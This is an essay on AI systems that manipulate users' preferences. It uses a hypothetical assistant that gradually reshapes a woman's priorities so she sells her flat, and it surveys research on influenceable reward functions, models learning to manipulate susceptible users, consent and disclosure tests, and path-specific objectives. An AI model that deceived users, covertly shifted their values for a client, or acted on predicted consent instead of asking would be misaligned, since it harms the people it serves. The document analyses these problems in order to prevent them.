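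One could instead ask Mara on the first day how much total change she would accept. If she would tolerate ten points, the assistant would have to stop at the 11th conversation. But a student who thinks family life is dull might also veto becoming the parent she will be at 35, who would never want to go back. The first day is also an arbitrary starting point. Someone who first applied the test after the hundredth conversation would protect the priorities the assistant had just produced, and treat the sister's attempts to talk Mara out of them as the threat.

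The later Mara is content. She thinks she used to be sentimental about the neighbours, and selling is right by her present scores, but those scores are what we wanted to check. If her sister had hired the assistant to make Mara more attached to the flat, 100 conversations might have left her just as content. If she would approve of either result, her approval is not evidence in favour of the one she got.

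Bruckner's amended test improves on this, because Mara would also have to consider how she came by her priorities. Learning that the buyer's assistant chose every topic might shock her into starting again. She might also be furious with the buyer and still want to sell, just as Amy can resent her parents and keep playing tennis. Either way, she would reflect using the new scores. Mele's historical condition on values doesn't obviously help, because the assistant influenced her through her own thinking and never bypassed it.

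Who started the process seems to matter more than any of the three approvals. If Mara had to move abroad, she might ask an assistant to loosen her attachment to the flat, and the same 100 conversations would then look like character planning. Colburn allows that someone who fails to change her own tastes might ask an expert in covert persuasion to change them. She would then know that covert methods were being used on her, because she chose them.

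The small changes in the example may not add up as it assumes, since most of the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had faded some months later. If 5% of the accumulated shift in Mara's priorities fades between conversations, the total levels off at about 20 points and she keeps the flat. To make her sell within 100 conversations, the assistant would have to keep the fading below about half a percent each time. But the opinions in those experiments were about public policy, and participants had little reason to think about them again. Mara would be living with her new priorities, and if they led her to stop visiting her neighbours, the friendships might weaken.

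### Models in which the reward function changes

Designers of AI systems usually represent what a person wants as a reward function, which scores each thing the system might do, and train the system to get the highest total score. This works only if the function stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models situations in which a person's reward function can change over time and the system can influence that change.

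Carroll and colleagues' model has a state of the world *s*, a set of actions *a* and a "cognitive state" θ, which covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. After each action, a transition function T(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) gives the probability of each combination of new world state and new cognitive state. Every θ has its own reward function R_θ, so two versions of one person can score the same action differently. They call the situation normatively ambiguous if no way for the system to behave is best according to every version of the person it could bring about.

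Their simplest example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at +100. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at each step has a total of −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. Over any period longer than two steps, its best plan is to convert him, because the converted Bob's scores outweigh the original Bob's objection.

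Mara's three kinds of approval have rough counterparts among the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence that ends in approval can pay |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in her first preferences, or make her later self miserable |
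| Natural-shifts reward | The people she would have become without the AI | It can't reward improvements on that course, and still permits some unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Often the AI may do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | It permits quick tricks and makes the system less capable |
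| Privileged reward | One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can turn her into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every version the AI could bring about | Often the AI may do nothing |

A system that optimises for a person's initial reward, meaning the preferences they had at the start, can still influence their later wishes. The initial reward looks like the safest choice because the system ignores those later wishes and so has no direct reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry, and he will come to hate the life. The assistant will then keep encouraging him because it still follows the preferences he had as a young man.

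Among existing systems, recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to the real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training chatbots on human ratings can resemble the final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, and it may have influenced their rating. Carroll and colleagues link this to flattery by chatbots. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions and don't prove that any particular product manipulates its users.

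A system that plans further ahead has more time to make up the reward it loses while changing someone. Suppose Mara's assistant earns a reward each day for her satisfaction. It spends 100 days changing her tastes, which lowers its reward by one point a day, and afterwards it earns half a point more each day than it would have without the change. After 180 days it is still 60 points behind, but after a year it is 32.5 points ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change, provided that it plans far enough ahead.

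Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, which people enjoy briefly before they lose trust in the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable") is their own proposal. The system may influence someone only if every version of her that it could bring about would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as if the system had done nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, it chooses one where no other passing plan would make some version better off without making another worse off. A maths tutor might pass if all a pupil's possible selves were glad of the lessons. But in Bob's case the only plan that passes is to do nothing. The rule also becomes stricter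 as the system gets better at changing people. An assistant that could turn Mara into almost anybody would have to meet the standards of almost every person she could become before it could influence her at all.

The mathematics doesn't determine which version of Bob should judge the change in his preferences. His case has the same structure if we replace conspiracy theories with early-morning exercise, which he hates at first and later comes to love, but many people would then side with the later Bob. The model also can't directly express a wish about how one's preferences should change, such as "I don't mind growing fonder of the country, but not because a salesman arranged it". Carroll and colleagues mention this limitation and suggest letting reward functions score the changes between reward functions. They also assume throughout that the system knows every version's preferences exactly,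 so better prediction wouldn't remove the difficulty. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory that resolves it.

Later experiments showed that the incentive can shape what a model learns. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only about 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everybody else, which a check of average behaviour would easily miss.

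In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that safety rules for chatbots target the wrong sources of harm. In long use, the harm usually comes from how the whole relationship develops. Many small affirmations can strengthen a delusion, or a chatbot that is always available can make friendships seem like hard work. Banning warm language wouldn't prevent this, because "I understand, and I am here" and "That sounds difficult; here are some options" can do the same harm if the user can get either without limit. Special rules for listed groups such as the elderly wouldn't prevent it either, because someone who needed no protection in January may need it in March after a divorce. The researchers propose that systems respond to risky situations as they develop, including when a user grows more dependent or leaves more decisions to the system. They haven't tested this conceptual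 argument on users, but it describes the weakness that the assistant exploited with Mara.

### Evidence from weeks of use

Cathy Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial in 2025 with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

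The chatbot's voices seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Talking about personal topics slightly increased loneliness and tended to reduce dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less. However, the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial measured mood, habits and dependence, so it doesn't show whether anybody's values changed.

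Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying changes in what people want. In randomised trials with 3,532 participants, they adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first. Over a month of use, their enjoyment declined, but signs of attachment grew and they became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. The month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological and social health. Participants' beliefs about AI consciousness also changed.

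Wanting something more while enjoying it less is the reverse of what happened to the fox, who stopped wanting something he would still have enjoyed. This pattern also counts against using later approval as the test, at least if we judge approval by whether people come back. But coming to want a chatbot's company more is a much smaller change than coming to rank sisters, neighbours and money differently.

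*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, lead her to value judgements that weren't authentically hers, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Claude sometimes passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account, and sometimes wrote personal messages that users apparently sent word for word.

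Users rated conversations with more disempowerment potential more highly than others, as the work of Carroll and colleagues would suggest. Such potential also became more common over the period studied, though the reason can't be established from the data. If severe potential for distorted value judgements were spread randomly across conversations, someone who had 100 conversations would have about a 5% chance of encountering it at least once. But the spread is probably not random, because many of the cases are likely to come from the same troubled users.

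Of the three studies, only this one looks at value judgements directly, but it rates what a conversation might do and doesn't track whether people changed. It would also probably miss what happened to Mara, since a rater who read any one of her 100 conversations would find a true remark about her sister's travels. Detecting that kind of drift would require people to rank their priorities before they started and again months later, after using assistants with randomly assigned aims. A comparison group whose assistants weren't trying to change them would be essential, because people's answers drift anyway, as Park and colleagues' repeat survey showed.

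## Possible consent as a test for deception and coercion

Mara accepted every remark in the 100 conversations that changed what she wanted, and she was happy with the result. But she couldn't have agreed to let the buyer's assistant choose the topics, because she didn't know it was doing so. Many philosophers who follow Kant think her inability to agree matters more than whether she would have minded.

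In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says we must always use humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here is the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning. The rule doesn't forbid people to use each other. In one of Kant's examples, which Kleingeld cites in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, you use a mason to build a house and the mason uses you to earn money.

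Kant's example of using somebody merely as a means is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. Kant says the lender "cannot possibly" agree to this, but he explains this so briefly that his readers still disagree about why.

### Knowledge and power

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes "cannot" literally in the claim that a deceived lender cannot consent. The lender thinks he is parting with his money for a week, when in fact he won't get it back. He can't agree to give it away because he hasn't been told that he is doing so. This is true even if he would have been glad to give the money away, just as stealing an object is still theft if its owner was about to give it to you as a present.

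Korsgaard concludes that a person can agree to something only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. Deception removes that knowledge, and coercion removes that power. An action fails Korsgaard's test if it depends on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness.

In *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), Onora O'Neill argues that people can consent only if they could also have dissented, meaning that their refusal would have stopped or changed what was planned. Mara can say no to a buyer who threatens to flood her flat, but her refusal doesn't remove the threat.

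*Between Consenting Adults* (2006), Ethics Summarily's blog summary of O'Neill's article, explains that she also rejects two simpler ideas about treating others as persons. The first is that we should be warm towards people. But a salesperson can be impersonal without wronging anyone, and a charming seducer may wrong someone badly. The second is that we should get their actual consent. But it is often unclear what somebody has agreed to, and they may consent to one part of a plan, as Mara did when she agreed to chat with the assistant, without consenting to the part that matters morally.

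O'Neill thought people who are close need to be especially careful, because they know what the other person finds hard to refuse. The assistant has this information about Mara too, though it isn't close to her.

### Why the choice may have causes

Korsgaard stresses that the impossibility isn't psychological. Whether Mara can consent doesn't depend on how likely she is to agree, so a prediction of her answer doesn't settle it. Suppose that earlier causes fully determine her choices and that the assistant predicts them perfectly. If it makes her a plain offer, she can consent, because she knows the terms and keeps the flat unless she says yes. If it lies about the terms, she can't consent, although her choices are equally determined in both cases.

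A passage in Korsgaard's article complicates this. She writes that, for Kant, a person is a "first cause" who starts a chain of events, whereas a tool is only a link in one. The liar treats his victim's reason as a link, because he works out what will make the victim hand over the money. If nobody is a first cause, then everybody is always a link, and lying no longer seems different from other ways of influencing people. Byrnes reached much the same conclusion about manipulation.

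Korsgaard's two conditions don't need that picture, because they concern whether Mara's informed decision comes between the proposal and the outcome, not whether her decision has causes. Kant didn't think predictability ruled out freedom either. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that if we knew all of a man's motives and circumstances, we could calculate his conduct as reliably as an eclipse and still call him free. His reason depends on a distinction between people as they appear and as they are in themselves, which many philosophers reject, but compatibilists can accept his conclusion for their own reasons.

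### Lies that fail and lies that please

Korsgaard argues that even if the lender knows the promise is false and wants the borrower to have the money, he does not accept a false promise. If he says he knows, he is making a gift. If he keeps quiet and hands over the money, he is only pretending to accept the promise.

The assistant might tell Mara that its client is dying and needs to live near the hospital. She sees that this is untrue but sells because she likes the price. Her choice is voluntary, but the assistant still did something she couldn't have agreed to. A test of possible consent therefore counts the lie as wrong even though it didn't deceive her. This is an advantage in a rule for AI systems, since a system shouldn't get credit because somebody happened to see through its lie.

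Korsgaard also thinks that someone who is being deceived may lie in return. In her example, a philanthropist pretends to be taking a survey to find deserving people to give money to. Someone who has guessed his plan may give him false answers, although it would be better to tell him that the trick is sneaky. By this reasoning, if Mara discovers that her answers to the assistant's friendly questions are used to model her, she may mislead it. Korsgaard says that a murderer who counts on an honest answer treats the other person's integrity as "a useful sort of predictability", which is also how the assistant uses Mara's honesty.

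Surprise parties are harder for Korsgaard's test to accommodate. Mara's friends tell her they are taking her to a quiet dinner. Their plan works only because she doesn't know about it, so it fails the test, as the false promise does. Korsgaard accepts that every lie is wrong by the standard of treating people as ends, and she sees a version of the same fault even in tidying up an anecdote to get the right reaction. Most people will find this too strict. *Respectful Lying* (2016) argues, against both Korsgaard and O'Neill, that a lie to an innocent and competent person can sometimes respect her autonomy.

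Mara's friends could get her consent to surprises in general. If she says in January that she loves surprises, they have her permission to deceive her for one in June. The buyer's assistant couldn't get her permission to mislead her about the building whenever this would help its client if it explained what it was asking for. But general permissions are easy to abuse. If Mara once ticked a box to receive "timely messages", the buyer will say that she agreed to be messaged on the anxious evening.

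### Justified threats

*On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) gives two examples of permissible threats. A coach tells her players that anyone who comes late will run laps, and a prosecutor gets a defendant to plead guilty to one crime by threatening to charge him with others that she has good reason to think he committed. In both cases the threatened act is also permissible, which the paper suggests is no coincidence. But the players can't cancel the rule by refusing to agree to it, and a suspect can't stop his arrest by objecting. If every action that people can't stop by refusing treats them merely as means, then coaches and police officers regularly treat people merely as means.

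Japa Pallikkathayil's account of coercion deals with such cases better. In *The Possibility of Choice* (2011), she asks what is wrong with the clearest examples of coercion instead of trying to define the word. As Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Workplace Coercion* summarises her answer, a mugger impairs his victim's normative authority, which is the victim's power to change what others may do, for example by giving them her money or letting them into her home. She can't use that power properly because the mugger won't let her end the encounter. She is entitled to veto his plan because the plan is to wrong her.

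People aren't entitled to veto everything that limits their options. In the same article's example, someone with a matching kidney offers to sell it to a patient for $5,000. In a sense he is also saying "your money or your life", but the patient has no right to his kidney. Pallikkathayil makes a similar point about an employer who threatens to fire a worker for being late, since carrying out that threat is permissible.

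This explains why Mara's signature doesn't bind her after the threat to flood her flat. She normally has the power to give the flat to someone else, but the buyer has left her no way to keep things as they were. As with the baseline accounts, it makes no difference whether he was certain she would sign.

Pallikkathayil's account works less well for an employer who demands sex from a worker and threatens to fire her if she refuses. If the contract lists the permitted grounds for dismissal, Pallikkathayil can say that firing the worker would wrong her. Otherwise, Pallikkathayil has to find some other wrong, such as offering to pay for sex or changing the job so drastically. Those explanations seem to miss what is worst about the threat. Like Wertheimer, Pallikkathayil needs to know what rights people have before she can say which threats coerce, although she adds an explanation of how coercion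 damages consent.

### People who would have agreed

Kleingeld thinks Korsgaard's test is too permissive. Suppose a surgeon kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five patients. A radical altruist could knowingly agree to this, so the nature of the act doesn't make consent impossible. If the test requires only that consent be possible, the surgeon hasn't used the man merely as a means, even though he never agreed. Korsgaard could answer that this man had neither knowledge nor power, but then her test would depend on what actually happened to him, not just on the kind of act.

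On Kleingeld's reading, O'Neill tests whether an act uses people by asking whether those affected could agree to the principle behind it. Kleingeld objects that this test counts too many acts as using people. Someone who never helps others and lets a stranger drown acts on a principle the stranger can't accept, but he isn't using the stranger, even though he behaves badly.

Derek Parfit read Kant as forbidding us to treat people in ways to which they could not *rationally* consent. Kleingeld reports that Parfit applied this to a case in which someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The man could rationally accept his death because it saves more lives, so the principle doesn't forbid the push. Parfit took this as a reason to reject Kant's principle, but Kleingeld doubts that Kant ever held it. This version would be very convenient for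 a predictor, because if the price is high enough that Mara could rationally sell, the principle alone gives the buyer no reason to wait for her answer.

Kleingeld's own reading requires actual consent and depends on how the influencer reasons. On this reading, you use someone merely as a means if you use her for your ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on her genuine consent to being used in that way. Kant says that a servant being hired "must also will it". Fair terms that he could have accepted aren't enough, because he may prefer another job.

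It is also not enough that the other person happens to consent. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who subjects prisoners to dangerous experiments. One prisoner, a utilitarian, sincerely agrees, but the dictator would have used him even if he had refused. Kleingeld thinks the dictator uses this prisoner merely as a means too, and would still do so if she picked only willing victims because it amused her. An assistant that asks Mara's permission only because asking closes more sales is similar, since it would stop asking if something else worked better.

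Kleingeld's account also has difficulties. Resuscitating an unconscious jogger seems permissible, although she can't consent. Kleingeld replies that a rescuer who simply wants to save the jogger isn't using her. If he only wants to become famous, he does use her merely as a means, but his act is still permissible and the fault lies in his reasoning. Theft is a problem because Kant counts attacks on property as using people, but a man who takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car may never think about its owner, so it is hard to say that she plays any part in his reasoning. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024), Kleingeld continues to defend the account against her critics.

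### Whether a prediction can replace an answer

Suppose the buyer raises his offer. The assistant is 99% sure that Mara would accept if asked, and it has a stored copy of her electronic signature. May it complete the sale without asking her?

Three things that people call consent are easy to confuse here:

- **Predicted consent** is what Mara would say if somebody asked her now.
- **Hypothetical consent** is what she would say under better conditions, for example if she were calm and well informed.
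- **Given consent** is what she has actually agreed to.

They can all differ. On an anxious evening, Mara might accept an offer that she would refuse if she were calm, and so far nobody has asked her.

The assistant has only predicted consent. If it does the same to 1,000 such owners and its 99% estimate is right, about ten will lose homes they would have refused to sell. It will also have trouble checking that estimate, because it no longer gets the owners' answers.

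A perfect predictor would avoid these mistakes, but it still wouldn't have Mara's consent. The philosopher Neil Manson calls the power to permit something by consenting discretionary, meaning that the person decides whether to use it. Predicting that Mara would consent is therefore different from her consenting. In Nahmias and Thompson's story, the neuroscientists knew how Jill would vote, but nobody would let them fill in her ballot. If the assistant doesn't ask Mara, she can't stop the sale by refusing, so she has lost the power that Korsgaard's test requires.

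Manson also examines the view that a mental act alone can be consent. On that view, a machine that could read Mara's mind might detect that she had already consented, even if she hadn't said so. But the 99% is a forecast of what she would decide after hearing the offer, and she hasn't decided yet.

Hypothetical consent is no better as a substitute for actual consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, not even a weak one. Kleingeld adds that using someone without her agreement uses her merely as a means, even when she ought to agree. So Kant's rule doesn't allow us to trick a selfish man into giving to a good cause.

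A prediction that someone would consent can sometimes justify acting without their consent. If a pipe bursts while Mara is on a plane, a neighbour with a key may go in and turn off the water, because he can't reach her and is sure she would want him to.

### Patients who can't answer

Doctors are often in the neighbour's position. When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, her relatives usually try to decide as she would have. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted patients' wishes correctly only about 68% of the time.

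Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of people with similar characteristics. Critics objected that such statistics don't reflect the patient's own values or her reasons for what she wants. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version, a language model trained on material from the patient herself, such as her earlier treatment decisions. They argued that it was technically feasible, could be more accurate, and would better reflect her own reasons.

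One worry about such a model is that a healthy person may never have formed a wish about ventilators, in which case the model would output a preference the person never had. Another is that relatives may trust an answer because it sounds like the patient. Results for digital twins support some caution. Twins seem to do best on questions close to what the person has already discussed, and many people have never discussed how they want to die.

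But even if the model were excellent, nobody would have to claim that its output was the patient's consent. It would help relatives and doctors make a decision that she can't make, and she would decide for herself again as soon as she could. Mara can answer today, so the buyer can't use this argument.

### Choosing the words of the question

Asking Mara isn't always enough either. Suppose the assistant's model gives these invented chances that she will agree:

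| How the assistant asks | Chance that she agrees |
|---|---|
| "Would you like to sell at this price?" | 40% |
| The same question, just after listing the repair bills | 65% |
| The same question and bills, on an anxious evening | 85% |
| "We will go ahead unless you object by Friday" | 99% |

The assistant can truthfully say there is a 99% chance she would agree, but only because it chose how to ask. Predicted consent always depends on how the question is asked. A model of a patient may likewise predict different answers depending on whether a doctor asks about "fighting on" or "a tube in your throat".

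If the assistant picks the last wording and Mara does nothing, the buyer will say that she consented. Under Kleingeld's account, this isn't genuine consent, because genuine consent can't result from misinformation or manipulation, and the person has to understand what she is agreeing to. Mara's silence until Friday is weak evidence that she understands. The second row is harder to judge because the bills are real and relevant.

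The safest remedy is not to let whoever wants a particular answer choose the wording. Mara's own solicitor could ask the question, or the buyer could use one standard form for every owner. Her answer might still depend on the wording, as anyone's might, but nobody would have chosen the wording to get that answer.

### The disclosure test

Korsgaard's condition about ignorance suggests a disclosure test, which is whether an influence would still work, or could still be defended, if its target knew how it operates. An influence that depends on the target's ignorance should fail once she is told. Alan Strudler came close to this test in 2005. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a chain of events was manipulative if it changed someone's behaviour only because she was unaware of it. Kant had a similar test for plans, based on whether one could announce them in advance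 without defeating them. At least one AI company has put a version of the disclosure test into the rules for its models.

The next table applies both versions of the test to the four things the assistant could do at the start. The chances after disclosure are invented, like the others.

| What the assistant does | What it would have to tell Mara | Chance of a sale before and after she knows | Could it defend this to her? |
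|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | "I have nothing to send you" | 20%, 20% | Yes, if it is true |
| Sends the true report | "I chose this report because it makes a sale more likely" | 45%, 43% | Yes, if it isn't hiding facts on the other side |
| Sends it on an anxious evening | "I waited until you were worried about money" | 70%, 43% | Hardly |
| Threatens her | "I am threatening you so that you will sell" | 95%, 95% | No |

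The test gives different results for the ordinary report and the message timed for Mara's anxious evening. Once Mara knows why the message came at nine o'clock, she can leave it until the morning, when it is no more effective than at any other time. If she were still too frightened to wait, the figure might stay near 70%, and the timing would pass the first version of the test even though it would be hard to defend.

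The threat passes the first version, because a threat works only if the victim knows about it. So do nagging, peer pressure and many guilt trips, which are hard not to notice, according to the encyclopedia. The threat fails the second version, but only because we already think that threatening people is indefensible, so the test adds nothing. A surprise party fails the first version, even though Mara's friends could defend it to her afterwards and she would probably thank them.

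Open threats pass the disclosure test because it includes only half of Korsgaard's idea. We can add her condition about power by asking whether the influence would still work if Mara knew about it and could also stop it. The threat then fails, because she would cancel the flood. Nagging fails as well, since it works by being unpleasant until someone gives in, and she would mute it. But the coach's rule about lateness now fails too, because most players would cancel the laps. To avoid that, we have to limit the test to things Mara is entitled to stop, as Pallikkathayil does, and this again requires a view about people's rights.

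A predictor can also account for disclosure by choosing the message that works best on Mara once she has read the explanation. In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference to what people chose. The chatbots' persuasion may still have been harmful, because the labels showed which books the chatbot was promoting but not that it was disparaging the others. Telling Mara "I send you whatever my model predicts will work" would be just as unhelpful, since it is true of every message. She would learn much more from seeing what the same assistant would have sent if its client had wanted her to stay.

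## Writing the distinctions into an AI system's objectives and rules

The buyer's assistant has a model of Mara made up of beliefs, moods and probabilities. If its makers want it to stop manipulating people, they have to give it something to calculate before it sends each message. They can't just tell it to respect her free will, because nothing in the model corresponds to free will.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes goes through every approach he could think of to defining these distinctions. He was hoping to find what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a True Name, roughly a definition that holds up even when a capable system searches it for loopholes.

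### What she would have wanted without the assistant

Max Harms works on corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it and helps them do so. In 2024 he suggested a stopgap, which penalizes an AI for any difference between what a person values and what she would have valued if it had done nothing. This applies the inaction baseline for side effects to her values. His formula multiplies two quantities:

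increase in the person's power × similarity of her values to those she would have had without the AI's actions

The similarity is 1 if her values would be the same either way, and it falls towards 0 as they move apart.

The penalty applies to the 100 conversations that changed what Mara wanted from a home, because without them she would still have rated living near her sister at 90 instead of 60. It applies even though each step was small and she was happy afterwards.

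But the formula treats all changes alike. Harms admits that it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy, because people sometimes rightly change their values after such discussions. It would also discourage the AI from protecting people against others who try to change their values. Suppose another salesman is trying to change Mara's priorities and would succeed if the assistant did nothing. If the assistant warns her about him, her values will differ from what they would have been without the warning, and its score will fall. One repair is to compare her values only over the next short step, but then a change of one point a day barely affects the score.

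Byrnes thought the stopgap was even worse than Harms did, because plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that the stopgap should protect only what people value for its own sake, and leave their plans open to change. Under that version, an AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it may not tell them harrowing stories about pigs to change how much they care about pigs, even if the stories are true.

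Byrnes agreed that he might have overstated the problem. The distinction works for the repair report, which changes Mara's plan but not her priorities. It is harder to apply to her neighbours, because she may never have had to decide whether she values knowing them for its own sake or because they feed her cat.

### What she would want after thinking it through

An alternative is to compare Mara's opinions with those she would reach by herself, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The assistant counsels her if it moves her towards those conclusions, and manipulates her if it moves her away. This test allows the philosophy lesson and the warning about the salesman.

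Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but doubts that such reflection has a definite result. Someone with infinite time to think might go mad. An AI that was sure of its estimate might also resist correction by people now, whose opinions are less considered. And like the rule for Mara's sister, the comparison depends only on the conclusion Mara reaches, so it allows the assistant to frighten her into the right one.

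A reader of Byrnes's post described a related proposal that he attributed to the theory team at ARC, an alignment research organization, though he was unsure he had understood it. Each action the AI could take leads to a different future version of the person, and the AI takes an action only if those versions, taken together, approve of it. In his example, an advertisement for paperclips is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants to fill the universe with paperclips. The version who saw the advertisement would approve, but nearly all the others would not have seen it. An honest AI could tell them what that universe would look like, so they would outvote the one who had.

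Under this rule, the versions of Mara who never had the 100 conversations would probably outvote the one who did. The rule is less strict than ParetoUD, which requires every possible version to be better off, so the AI can act more often. But someone must decide how much weight each version gets. If one available experience would make a person care more about cats than dogs, and no experience would do the reverse, the result depends on how likely we assume that experience to be. The reader guessed that, with an extremely capable AI, the method would produce worthless results if it consulted only future humans.

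### Cutting the path through her preferences

Both of these comparisons judge what Mara comes to want. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes changing what the system gets credit for. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if what we want for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's preferences are a good example, because there may be no ranking of them that a company ought to write down. The aim is to give the system no reason to change the delicate part, without specifying what state that part should be in.

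The method starts with a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decision, its goal and the things in between, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. The assistant decides on a message, and its goal is a sale. Mara's beliefs about the flat and her preferences lie in between. There are three routes from the message to the sale:

- message → belief → sale
- message → preference → sale
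- message → belief → preference → sale

The repair report influences her by the top route, because she learns what the repairs cost and decides to sell. Remarks that make her neighbours seem dull influence her by the middle route. On the bottom route, she learns something that changes what she wants. For example, she might visit a modern flat and discover that she loves not having a boiler.

A diagram allows a *control incentive* over a variable if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the goal. Two such chains run through Mara's preferences, so the assistant may gain by changing her preferences. We remove the incentive by cutting the arrows into her preferences from the message and from her beliefs.

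Nobody can cut these arrows inside Mara. The cut applies to the calculation that scores each message *m*. An ordinary assistant uses

P(sale | her beliefs after *m*, her preferences after *m*),

while an assistant with a path-specific objective uses

P(sale | her beliefs after *m*, her preferences after silence).

If a message works only by changing what she wants, the second formula gives it the same score as silence. The contributions in the table are invented percentage points, which are added to the 20% chance of a sale if the assistant stays silent. The diagram needs another box for her mood, because the anxious evening works through that rather than through her beliefs or preferences.

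| Message | Through belief | Through preference | Through mood | Real chance of a sale | Score with preference cut | Score with preference and mood cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| True repair report | 25 | 0 | 0 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Same report on an anxious evening | 25 | 0 | 25 | 70% | 70% | 45% |
| Remarks that loosen her ties to her neighbours | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
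| Suggesting a trial week in a modern flat | 5 | 30 | 0 | 55% | 25% | 25% |
| False report that the building is sinking | 55 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Cutting the preference routes removes the assistant's reason to make the remarks about Mara's neighbours and most of its reason to suggest the trial week, which might be the best advice anyone could give her. The same would happen if Mara, rather than the buyer, had hired the assistant and its goal were her satisfaction, because it would get no credit for helping her discover that she wants something different.

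The cut protects against timing only if the designers thought to declare mood delicate too. It never rules out the false report, because false and true reports influence Mara by the same route. If the designers cut that route as well, every message scores 20% and the assistant has no reason to send the true report either. So designers can use the method to specify which parts of Mara the assistant may use, but they need a separate rule about honesty for the parts left open.

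Still, it answers one of Byrnes's worries, because a system can leave a route out of a calculation without believing in free will. The better its model of Mara, the better it can do the calculation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when effects run over several steps, experiments alone generally can't measure the effect along a chosen route. No one can observe Mara with the beliefs one message gave her and the preferences she would have had after another. The designers need a simulation or extra assumptions, and a good predictor would supply the simulation.

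Designers must also choose which preferences the system should assume in place of her changed ones. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how her preferences would develop if the system followed some trusted default behaviour. Where that is impossible, designers can use a rule of thumb for how such preferences usually drift, or freeze them as they are. In 2021, Tom Everitt and others had already proposed freezing a model of a person's preferences. In every case, the assumed preferences must not depend on the message being evaluated, or the incentive to change her preferences returns.

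Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the resulting behaviour with an agent hurrying to an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent could push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him, but one with a path-specific objective calculates as if he stayed where he was, so it goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, however, it takes the short way because the path is now clear. This seems reasonable for paths but less reassuring in Mara's case. If the assistant happened to weaken her friendships by chatting with her every day, and then took her new preferences as its starting point, it could use them to sell her a move.

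They also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, so it could raise its scores by making their tastes more predictable. All three ways of filling in the preferences slowed the drift in users' tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did somewhat even when a system recommended articles at random.

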